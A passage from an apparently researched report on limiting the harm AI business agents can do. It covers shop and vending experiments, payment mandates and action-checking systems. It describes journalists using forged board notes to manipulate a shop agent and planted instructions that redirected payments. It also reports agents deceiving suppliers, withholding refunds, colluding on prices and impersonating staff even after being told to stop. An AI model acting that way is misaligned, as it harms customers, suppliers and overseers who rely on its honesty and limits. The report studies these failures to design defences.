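Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the set-ups from both phases. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) summarises the newspaper's report. Nearly 70 journalists used the Slack channel where Claudius took requests, and they twice persuaded it to cut all its prices to zero. The first time, they convinced it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they showed it forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of its AI supervisor. Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which arrived and were given away. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

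The forged notes exposed a weakness in using one agent to supervise another. The journalists could get free goods without the supervisor's approval by persuading Claudius that the supervisor no longer had authority. A minimum price built into the payment software would have applied whatever Claudius believed about the board.

These trials give little idea of how often agents would fail with ordinary customers, because many of the staff and journalists were trying to trick them. The effect of each change is also unclear, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and supervision during the second phase. Its staff also gradually tired of asking for deals, which would have reduced discounts even without a supervisor. The models are now out of date. Newer ones may know about the Onion Futures Act or refuse to hire a guard, but a better model would not extend the purchase check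 to contracts or job offers.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave agents a much narrower range of actions. Claude briefly interviewed 69 employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week, the agents could list items, make offers and close deals in a Slack channel without human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. The employees rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

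It would be easy to conclude that agents do well when they can only trade, but the two projects differed in many other ways.

| | Project Vend, phase two | Project Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Main actions | Research, pricing, refunds, credits, promises to customers, purchases | Listing, offering and closing deals |
| Human approval | Before purchases | None |
| Length | Many months | One week |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 in the run that counted |
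| Other side | Staff, some trying to trick the agent | Agents of volunteer colleagues |

The narrower range of actions does explain why an error in Project Deal could not spread far. The agents could not change shop prices, grant refunds or replace a supervisor. A bad deal could cost someone part of a small budget, and the two owners had to meet before any goods changed hands.

Nobody in Anthropic's market ended up with an illegal contract, more likely because nobody asked for one than because the agents couldn't agree to one. Anthropic did not make the market especially adversarial. The agents negotiated in ordinary language and could agree to things that were not goods, so an agent could presumably have agreed to an onion contract. One pair, for example, arranged for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, and one of the agents invented details about moving into a new home during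 the conversation.

The narrow range did not make the agents good at trading either. One bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for research, and in two of them it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In one case, the stronger model sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while the weaker one got $38 for the same bicycle from the same buyer. People rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Owners asked to approve each deal might therefore have rejected the second snowboard but accepted many of the poor prices.

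### Microsoft's simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied agents on both sides of a simulated market. The team, mostly from Microsoft, created up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors. Agents had five actions: search, send a message, propose an order, pay and fetch new messages.

The researchers scored each purchase with a formula, in which V is the value of meeting the customer's request, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price:

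U = V × F − P

V is twice the average price of the items, so a dish that costs $10 on average has a value of $20. An agent that buys it for $9 from a restaurant with everything the customer wanted gains $11. If the customer also wanted outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the agent loses $9.

When a perfect search tool gave agents the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible total gain. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 made their choices worse still, reducing the total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model also favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever accepting the third.

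In the Magentic Marketplace simulation, some businesses put fake instructions in their descriptions, such as a command to always choose that restaurant. This often redirected all the payments made by GPT-4o and two smaller models, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The errors couldn't spread beyond payments, because the simulation had no leases, staff or software for the agents to change. It therefore tests several steps of buying and selling, but not a wide range of business actions. All the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages probably don't describe current agents.

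### Vending-Bench

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. The model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and handles complaints. These tasks are more varied than those in Magentic Marketplace, but they all belong to one small business.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives September 2026 results for three models, each of which started with $500 and ran the business six times. GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. GPT-6 Astra holds the record at $15,515. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the record.

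The balances don't show how the models made their money. Andon Labs found that all three September models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. In a real business, this could lead to lawsuits or the loss of a supplier, but the score measures only the money in the simulated account.

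An earlier competition between models produced the opposite of Claudius's generosity. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and had no clear penalty. A cap on refunds would have suited Claudius but would not help here, because a control that only checks an agent's actions can't detect its failure to act.

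The models could also email their competitors. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how the models began to coordinate prices, which can be illegal in a real market. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. A limit on prices would not necessarily have revealed the collusion, because the models made the agreement by email.

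### Andon Labs' shop and café

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses, where they have a much wider range of actions. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna received $100,000, a company card, internet access and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired staff. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit.

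Luna wrote an attendance policy and later lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but for months Luna only issued warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs, which legally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

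Luna also makes dozens of decisions a day without review, including orders, prices and staff schedules, according to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name. Luna asks people for help when a tool breaks, when it lacks a capability or when it is unsure about strategy. That rule would not have helped with the attendance policy, because an agent that has forgotten a policy has no reason to be unsure about it. The bottle shop's agent would not have asked for help either, since it had no doubt about its old note.

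Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 and put another agent, Mona, in charge. Mona runs on Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers without help. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona also set up electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained an outdoor seating permit. In May, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget of about $21,000. Some of the spending went to setting up the café.

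Mona's mistakes often made work for other people. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' own account. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel a mistaken order. Its first application for outdoor seating included a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned the application for revision. A member of Andon Labs' staff attributed Mona's repeated orders to its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once earlier orders dropped out of the window, Mona had no record of them.

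PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona, the AI running the café, wrote to alcohol licensing officials in the name of an Andon Labs employee, apparently to get a faster answer. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same with another employee's name.

Willison considers it unethical to impose such mistakes on people who never agreed to take part, and wants a human to review outgoing actions that affect others. This rule would cover the sketch, the emails and the onion contract, though they are different kinds of action. It would also require many reviews, because most of what a shop or café does affects someone outside it.

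Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives agents the widest range of actions of all, as AIs invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Eight of these businesses, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes, had made 11 sales in total and lost between $18 and $503 each. These losses show that the agents struggled to find customers, but they are not evidence of errors spreading, because a new business can lose that much without any mistake.

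### The missing experiment

The experiments that allowed more kinds of action produced more varied failures, but they also used different models, lasted longer and involved different people. To find out whether the range of actions itself makes failures worse, researchers would need to give the same agent the same task many times and vary only what it can do.

The bottle shop could serve as a test. In every run, the agent would start with the same outdated note about the order form, and a simulated supplier would later deliver the goods and send invoices.

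| Version | Tools the agent sees | Actions that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Orders | Orders |
| Drafts only | Orders, payments, contracts, pricing code | Orders, with everything else saved as a draft |
| Wide | Orders, payments, contracts, pricing code | All of them |

Researchers would record the total loss, the domains where it occurred, and whether the agent corrected the original mistake. They would also need to count completed tasks, because an agent that does nothing causes few losses of this kind. A wider range of actions might even help, for example by letting the agent email the supplier to check the quantity.

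The drafts-only version separates two ways that extra tools might increase losses. They might confuse the agent and make it place worse orders, much as extra search results led to worse choices in Magentic Marketplace, or they might let the same bad order do more damage. Suppose the average loss is $400 in the narrow version, $500 with drafts only and $1,300 in the wide version. Confusion would then account for $100 of the $900 increase, and letting the tools take effect would account for $800. In that case, the owner could keep the tools visible and require approval before they take effect. If confusion accounted for most of the increase, she would do better to remove the tools.

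Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. Goel compared the same agent with a longer and a shorter list of tools, and Xie and colleagues compared skills used separately and together. Both found more problems with the wider range, but neither traced a single business error through orders, contracts and payments. Magentic Marketplace could be a starting point, since Bansal and colleagues designed it so that researchers can add actions such as refunds without rebuilding the existing agents.

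Researchers would need many more runs than most business simulations use. If errors spread in 10% of narrow runs and 20% of wide ones, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 200 runs of each version. Vending-Bench uses five or six runs per model. That is enough to show large differences in average profit, but a failure that occurs in one run out of ten could easily never appear.

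## Can signed payment permissions keep an agent to its task?

Claudius needed a person's approval before each purchase. Other agents can buy without asking, because the user has already given them an access token that covers orders.

The user typically grants this token by logging in to the service and approving a list of actions. The agent then attaches the token to each request. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that developers often give agents long-lived tokens because this is the fastest way to get the agents working. Many of these are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who gets a copy.

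A token contains no information about its task, so after the task ends, it keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it. Its scope may permit orders in general, but it doesn't specify a particular product or record a decision not to buy.

### An unwanted shirt

Suppose a user gave an agent access to her account at a clothes shop some weeks ago. Today she asks it to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, uses this example to explain why such a dispute is hard to settle. The shop has an order from her account, the payment service has a charge, and the agent's provider has her instruction. All three records may be accurate, but the shop received only a valid token that covered checkout, and the instruction not to buy never left the provider.

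A narrower token would be enough here. If the provider requested a new token for each task and the shop offered a search-only token, the shop would refuse the order. NIST recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that work at only one service.

Tokens are less suited to conditional instructions, such as "buy this shirt if it drops below $25". NIST mentions newer standards that let a token carry finer permissions. Payment companies have mostly turned to signed mandates instead.

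### How AP2 works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for secure login. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two mandates for each purchase. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

If the user is present, she sees the finished order and signs both mandates for it. If she won't be there, she signs "open" mandates, which set limits, and the agent may complete a purchase within them. For the shirt under $25, this would work as follows:

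1. The agent drafts the open mandates. The checkout mandate names the shirt, the quantity and the shop, and the payment mandate sets the maximum price and the card.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen controlled by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows the limits to the user. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. They include a key that ties them to her agent.
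3. When the price drops, the shop prepares an order and signs it. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact order.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks the signatures and the payment limits, then releases a payment token.
5. The shop checks that the order is the one it prepared and that it meets the limits in the checkout mandate. Its payment processor checks that the payment token belongs to this order.
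6. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

A hash links these documents. It is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one character produces a different code. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the shop's order, so the checks fail if anyone attaches the payment to another order.

Ordinary code must do all the checks. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers cannot yet prevent prompt injection, in which outside text hijacks an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

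Under AP2, the user who asked the agent only to find a shirt would have signed no mandate, and the shop would have to refuse the order. This protects her only at shops that require a mandate. Many agents and shops will use AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared system for the whole shopping process, where mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them. A shop that still accepts ordinary tokens could sell her the shirt without one.

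An old mandate can cause the same trouble as an old token. If the user signed a mandate for a shirt last week and it is still open, the agent could use it today despite her new instruction. The specification recommends the shortest workable expiry time, and the open mandates in its examples last one hour, but an agent waiting for a price to drop may need a mandate that lasts weeks.

The agent must not use the same open mandate for a second order unless it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. The agent's own software has to enforce this rule. Wallets and payment processors may reject duplicates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

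### The limits a mandate can set

The table shows AP2's main limits, with invented values for the bottle shop's monthly order of 20 cases at $120 each.

| Limit | Who checks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Shop | This supplier only |
| Items and quantity | Shop | Exactly 20 cases |
| Amount of each payment | Wallet | At most $3,000 |
| Frequency and number of payments | Wallet | Monthly, at most 12 |
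| Total spending | Wallet | At most $30,000 |
| Payment method | Wallet | The company card |
| Payment date | Wallet | During May |

These limits would probably have stopped the order for 480 cases if the supplier had used AP2. The agent expected to pay $2,400, so it would have drafted a mandate for about that amount, and the wallet would have refused even the $14,400 deposit. The owner's $15,000 cap let the deposit through because a general cap has to allow the shop's largest legitimate payment, while a mandate has to allow only one purchase.

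The quantity limit might not have helped. In AP2, an item has an identifier and a title, and its quantity is a whole number without a unit. If the title didn't mention cases, the owner could have approved "480" on the trusted surface thinking it meant bottles. AP2's documentation is also ambiguous about units of money. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and it leaves unclear whether a total budget is in cents or dollars. A developer who guessed wrong would set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

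Each mandate has its own total, so two mandates with budgets of $30,000 each allow $60,000 of spending. An owner who wants one limit for the whole business has to add up the budgets herself.

A purchase can also meet every limit and still be a mistake. Suppose 20 cases of bottles arrived yesterday, but the agent's notes list them as out of stock. The agent orders another 20 cases from the right supplier for $2,400, and every check passes. According to AP2's documentation, the limits bound the worst case even when an agent chooses badly. They do cap the money spent under the mandate, but the shop still has $2,400 of bottles it doesn't need.

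### What the record can prove

In a dispute, an investigator can combine the two mandates with their receipts and recalculate the hashes to show which order the shop offered and which limits applied. That would quickly settle some arguments, such as a shop's claim that the user had approved a $40 shirt when her mandate set a $25 limit.

However, the record begins with the mandate, not the user's instruction. The agent drafts the mandate from its understanding of the task, and AP2 doesn't specify how. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected. A price on the trusted surface would reveal this misunderstanding only if the user read it before confirming.

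AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign a mandate with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. If the user later denies consenting, the main evidence against her is a signature from the company whose agent made the purchase.

AP2 doesn't specify who bears a loss, how a dispute should proceed, how long companies must keep the records or how an investigator can retrieve them. It also doesn't cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent.

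### Credentials from the card companies

A mandate proves what the user approved, but the agent still needs something to pay with. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) says that Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and American Express have each developed a limited credential that an agent can use in place of the real card number. Each credential depends on its company's own network, and no open standard covers them all.

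The companies also take different approaches to proving permission. Stripe's Link puts the limits on the credential itself. Mastercard worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a record of the user's approval that shops and card issuers can check independently. Visa and the internet company Cloudflare developed the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent signs its web requests and states whether it is browsing or trying to pay. A shop could then see that an agent had moved from searching to buying, but not whether the user had allowed it to.

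The card companies are still changing these systems. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) describes an effort to make the three companies' systems work together. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way for companies involved in a card payment to look up what the consumer authorised, and has released a draft for comment. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa launched a new version of its agent wallet, Visa CLI, in November.

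These protections also depend on how well companies implement them. AAIF cites July 2026 research that found 33 protocol vulnerabilities across three agentic commerce platforms. Weak verification in the payment process made the attacks possible no matter which model the agent used or how capable it was.

### What payment permissions leave open

All these schemes take effect when an agent shops or pays. Like the owner's payment cap, they would not have stopped the bottle agent from signing the storage contract or editing the pricing code.

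AP2 does little to restrict the terms of a purchase either. An owner can't use its standard limits to require a right of return or to rule out a contract that renews automatically. The order that the shop signs can record the terms, and a sample order in the documentation mentions standard shipping and 30-day returns.

### One reference for the whole task

Luitel proposes a system that starts with the user's instruction instead of the order. The agent's provider would keep the user's words and translate them into rules that other companies can enforce. For the shirt, the rules might be to search for 15 minutes, buy nothing and not let another agent buy anything either. The user would approve the rules, and the provider would sign a record that ties them to her account, the agent and the task.

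Each task would also get a random reference, which the agent would attach to every request. The shop, the payment service and the provider would store it with their records. The reference lets the shop find the signed rules and check them before it completes an order, but it gives no permission by itself. Because even a random number can help companies track a person, Luitel wants references to be short-lived and visible only to companies involved in the task.

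AP2 already has something similar in the hash that links an order to its payment. But that link starts at checkout, while a task reference would also connect the search and the original instruction. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a developing standard that would carry permission information from one service to the next and narrow the permissions along the way.

In the bottle shop, a shared reference would show that the order, the storage contract and the price cut all came from one request for 480 bottles. Preventing these actions would also require the storage company and the web shop's software to check the rules and refuse any request without a valid reference. Any company that skipped the check would leave a gap, and small suppliers would have little reason to adopt the system before most of their customers did.

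### NIST and the AI AGENT Act

NIST began work on related standards in February 2026 with a concept paper from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mainly ask questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how a company can give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

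The proposed project covers agents inside organisations, where a company can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. The project could therefore help the bottle shop restrict its agent's access to its own code, but it wouldn't help the clothes shop judge a customer's agent.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November. The listing still describes the project as "planned". NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". It announces a summary of the responses and invites further comments without a deadline.

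The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) covers consumer agents, which NIST has postponed addressing. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill without cosponsors on 21 July 2026, and it was referred to the Senate commerce committee (Congressional Record, 2026). It was pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it later that month.

The bill would let users appoint agents to act for them on large online platforms. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, follow users' instructions and keep auditable records in real time. NIST would identify or develop standards for limited, revocable permissions that others can verify.

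These duties might not have settled the dispute over the shirt. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), a June draft of the bill required agents to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. The shirt buyer's agent had valid authorisation to use her account, but not to make that purchase. Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence linking the instruction to the records of the shop and the payment service. The bill also doesn't specify who bears a loss or when an agent can legally bind its user.

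### Could mandates cover other actions?

AP2's documentation describes a method that doesn't depend on payments. A user signs a mandate, and another party requires it before an action takes effect, then returns a signed receipt. Developers may define new kinds of mandates and limits if they specify the fields and exactly how to check them. A checker must reject any mandate with a limit it doesn't recognise, so companies that haven't adopted a new limit would block the action rather than ignore the limit.

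The table applies this method to four other actions.

| Action | Who could demand a mandate | What it could limit | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting cloud storage | Cloud company | Volume and environment | Whether anyone still needs the data |
| Changing prices | Web shop's software | Products, size of the change, dates | Whether a sale makes sense |
| Signing a storage contract | Storage company or e-signature service | Other party, rent, length | Unusual clauses in the text |
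| Sending an email | Mail service | Recipients, attachments, number of emails | What the text promises |

The method suits deletions best. If Railway had required a mandate and Crane had signed one only for domain changes, Railway would have refused to delete PocketOS's database. A token limited to domain changes would also have prevented the deletion, so a mandate would have helped mostly because it would expire sooner and leave a better record.

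Mandates could also work for price changes, but only if the agent enters them in a form with fields for the product and the new price. An agent that edits the pricing code directly can change prices in ways that no simple check would detect. Businesses could make more actions suitable for mandates by replacing free text and code with forms, which would make those actions more like a trading algorithm's orders. But the agent would lose some of the flexibility that makes it useful.

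Emails are the hardest actions to control with mandates. A shop has a reason to ask for a mandate because it could lose money if the customer disputes the charge. But a supplier who receives an email accepting a price has little reason to ask whether the agent had permission to send it, and may start preparing the delivery at once.

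## Can a company check every kind of action before it takes effect?

Mandates suit actions that consist of a few fields, but a business agent also writes free text and code. Companies have long had a similar problem with staff. An office worker can promise a discount, order goods, sign a letter or change a spreadsheet, and no employer has a complete list of what an employee might do in a day.

### How companies check their employees

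Companies manage this partly through separation of duties, which divides a task among several people so that nobody can complete a harmful action alone. The idea comes from accounting, according to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), and catalogues of security controls now include it. In a company with a purchasing department, one person requests the bottles, a buyer orders them, a warehouse worker counts the delivery and an accountant pays. A buyer who invented an order would have to get it past both the warehouse worker and the accountant.

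A signing limit caps the value of the commitments an employee may make for the company without a more senior signature. A buyer with a $5,000 limit could order 20 cases of bottles for $2,400, but would need the owner's signature to order 480 cases for $57,600. The limit applies to the value of the commitment, so it takes effect before any payment is due.

Before paying, accountants also compare the order, the delivery record and the invoice. If the shop ordered 20 cases, received 18 and was billed for 20, they pay for 18. This check would not have caught the bottle mistake, because all three documents would list 480 cases. To catch it, the accountant would also have needed the original request for 480 bottles.

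All these checks can stop a mistake before the money leaves. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook for federal managers, also prioritizes controls that prevent problems.

### What carries over to agents

Checks on numbers carry over easily to agents, because software can compare an order with a signing limit regardless of who placed it. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a committee sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, says that companies still need the separation of duties in their existing systems. Its examples of work that AI can do include matching invoices to purchase orders. But it advises companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation, so an agent's matches also need to be checked.

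Separation of duties carries over only if the company also divides the credentials. *AuthorityLens* (2026) offers a way to test this by listing the outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file, and working out which groups of people and agents could cause each one. In its example, an agent that handles customers' cases gets direct access to payments and can then pay compensation alone. Adding agents increases the number that must act together only if each holds part of the authority. The bottle shop could split its agent into a "buyer" and an "accountant", but if both log in as the owner, either can still do everything the owner can.

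*L3M* (2026) describes software that enforces such splits. An agent can pass permissions to agents it creates but never grant any to itself, and an agent that prepares a letter can't send it. In another arrangement, one agent builds a program, and a second agent receives it by its hash and can run it but not change it. A shop could change prices this way, with one agent writing the new code and another putting exactly the approved version online.

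A company can also keep credentials away from agents. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a design in which the agent names the service it wants, and a separate vault makes the connection without revealing the password or token. If PocketOS had kept its token in such a vault, its agent couldn't have found it in a file. But the vault doesn't determine which actions the agent may take once connected, and the paper says much of the remaining risk lies there. The tests used one commercial product and involved only reading data, so they don't show what would happen if an agent tried to delete something by mistake.

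### Can one agent review another?

A second agent's judgement is harder to rely on than a second person's. Two agents running on the same model may share blind spots, as the shopkeeper agent and its supervisor did in Project Vend. Agents can also approve each other's requests, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* warns that this can amount to self-approval even when their roles are formally separate.

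Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a survey of AI trading agents, cites a comparison of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on four-option questions would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made even more similar errors.

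Suppose an agent places a wrong order in 2% of tasks, or 20 per 1,000. A reviewer that misses one wrong order in ten lets through 2 of those 20. If the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots and so misses six in ten, it lets through 12.

A reviewing agent can still be useful. In *Beyond Autonomy*, Pan and Hou (2026) tested one on 537 real tasks from a platform that companies use to manage their branches. A worker agent proposes an action and a gateway carries it out. For riskier tasks, a critic reviews the action first, and for the riskiest, a verifier also checks the result.

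| Set-up | Tasks completed | High-risk actions without review | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no checks | 62.4% | 12.8% | $0.042 |
| Checks matched to risk | 88.9% | 0.5% | $0.041 |
| The same without the critic | 79.3% | 6.3% | $0.039 |
| All checks on every task | 85.2% | 0.6% | $0.098 |

Removing the critic raises the share of unreviewed actions almost by definition, so the fall in completed tasks is better evidence that the critic helps. The critic also objected wrongly in 5% to 8% of cases. Checking everything more than doubled the cost and reduced the number of completed tasks, which Pan and Hou attribute to timeouts and needless interruptions. They didn't compare a critic on the worker's model with one on a different model, so their tests don't show how much shared blind spots matter.

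### A short list of typed tools

A company can avoid much of this reviewing by limiting what the agent can do. A typed tool accepts only certain fields, each with a fixed kind of value. Instead of a browser and an email account, the bottle shop's agent could have a single tool for ordering bottles. Its one field would be the number of bottles, in multiples of 24 and up to 600. The tool would convert bottles to cases and send the order to the usual supplier.

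An agent that enters 480 will then get 20 cases, regardless of its old note about the supplier's form. If the supplier changes the form again, the tool could order the wrong amount, but a programmer can test for that and fix it once.

This makes the agent similar to a trading algorithm. It can't sign a storage contract or change a price, so it can cause harm only by ordering, and the value of its orders roughly limits that harm. The largest order is 25 cases, or $3,000. If the tool also allows only one order a month, the agent can't spend more than $36,000 a year.

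Wang and Saxena recommend similar tools for trading agents, with separate permissions for reading and trading, and two approvals for large or urgent orders. In Pan and Hou's system, every tool request goes through a gateway that checks the request's form, the user's permissions, the brands and branches affected, the risk and whether the request is a duplicate. Pan and Hou say the agent can't bypass the gateway, but that is true only if it has no code runner or spare credential that reaches the same services another way.

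A typed tool normally checks one call at a time, so a programmer has to add any limit across several calls, such as one order a month. Nobody has to write rules for unforeseen actions, because the agent has no tool for them. But the agent also can't take a useful action unless somebody has built a tool for it. If the supplier runs out of bottles, this agent can't look for another supplier or email to ask when more will arrive.

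*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much ordinary work can be lost when an agent's actions are restricted. Its experiment used AgentDojo, which tests whether agents can finish tasks when outside text contains instructions meant to hijack them. One defence, Tool Filter, has a model select the tools for each task and removes the rest. It stopped all but 24 of 2,516 attacks, but the agent completed only 69 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 86 under the best defence on that measure. With a tool list written by someone who knows the job, the agent might complete more.

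### PROVISO: comparing an action with an alternative

A company can instead leave the agent its tools and check each action at the commitment point, after the agent proposes the action and before it is carried out. PROVISO, a system by Yan and colleagues, does this by checking where the action's content came from.

It separates trusted information, such as the user's request and the company's policy, from external information the agent has read, such as emails and invoices. An action is acceptable if the trusted information permits the operation and its target. The remaining details may come from either source. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice says to pay account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but not the account.

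PROVISO is a small neural network that learns to make this decision from examples with known outcomes. It estimates the value of the proposed action and of an alternative (either refusing or continuing the task another way), then picks the one with the higher estimate.

For a refusal, the comparison is simple. Let p be the probability that the action is unsafe. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so allowing the action has an expected score of 1 − p and refusing it has an expected score of p. The difference is:

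p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Refusing is therefore better when p is above one half. A company that fears unsafe actions more than lost work can choose a lower threshold. In the test of tool calls, PROVISO blocked a call once its estimate reached 0.005.

Yan and colleagues ran four main tests.

| Test | Decision | Failures to stop harm | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | Install a skill or reject it | 26 of 150 malicious skills | 15 of 1,500 harmless skills |
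| ANCHOR | Start a task or refuse it | Harm score of 0 on 300 harmful tasks | 0 of 80 harmless tasks |
| ToolSafe | Allow a tool call or block it | 1 of 340 unsafe calls | 5 of 367 safe calls |
| AgentDojo | Choose between two complete runs | 7 of 2,516 attacks | 12 of 97 ordinary tasks not completed |

No rival to PROVISO did better on both safety and useful work in any of these tests. The strongest rival on ToolSafe missed 33 unsafe calls and blocked 20 safe ones. In a separate payment test, the user authorised an invoice, and other records contradicted it in a quarter of cases. PROVISO got the recipient, amount, subject and date all right in about 88% of cases, with unsafe transfers below 0.4%.

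Tracking sources may not explain these results. When Yan and colleagues removed the labels that mark where each piece of text came from, the combined accuracy score on SkillsBench fell by only about half a point, which could be chance. They also trained PROVISO separately for each test and didn't try it on kinds of action it hadn't been trained for. Although PROVISO doesn't need someone to write a rule for each action, it still needs examples with known outcomes, and an unforeseen kind of action has none.

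On ToolSafe, PROVISO judges one call at a time but also reads the earlier steps. On AgentDojo, it compares two complete runs, each carried out first in a copy of the environment. A shop could copy its database to do the same, but the copy wouldn't show how a supplier would respond to an order.

The bottle order would pass a literal reading of PROVISO's rule, because the owner asked for an order from this supplier and the number 480 appears in her request. The storage contract and the price cut would fail because she asked for neither. The rule would allow the original mistake but stop it from spreading to contracts and code.

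### The Organizational Control Layer: repairing an action

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name (OCL) that compares each proposed action with the agent's role, the company's policies and its financial limits. OCL then approves, revises or blocks the action, or refers it to a higher authority, and records the decision. Revising an action can preserve useful work that blocking it would leave unfinished.

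Shi and colleagues tested OCL on an agent that sold goods to simulated buyers. The seller opened at $180 and could not go below $90, and the buyer could not pay more than $120. All 50 buyers were difficult. Some pleaded for very low prices, some tried to get private payment details or an unauthorised refund, and others refused to say what they wanted or wasted time.

With GPT-5.4 as the seller, OCL reduced the share of negotiations with an unsafe action from 88% to 0% and raised the share that ended in a valid deal from 12% to 96%. Without OCL, the seller reached a deal in 94% of negotiations, but most of those deals broke a rule.

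| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Valid deals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% |
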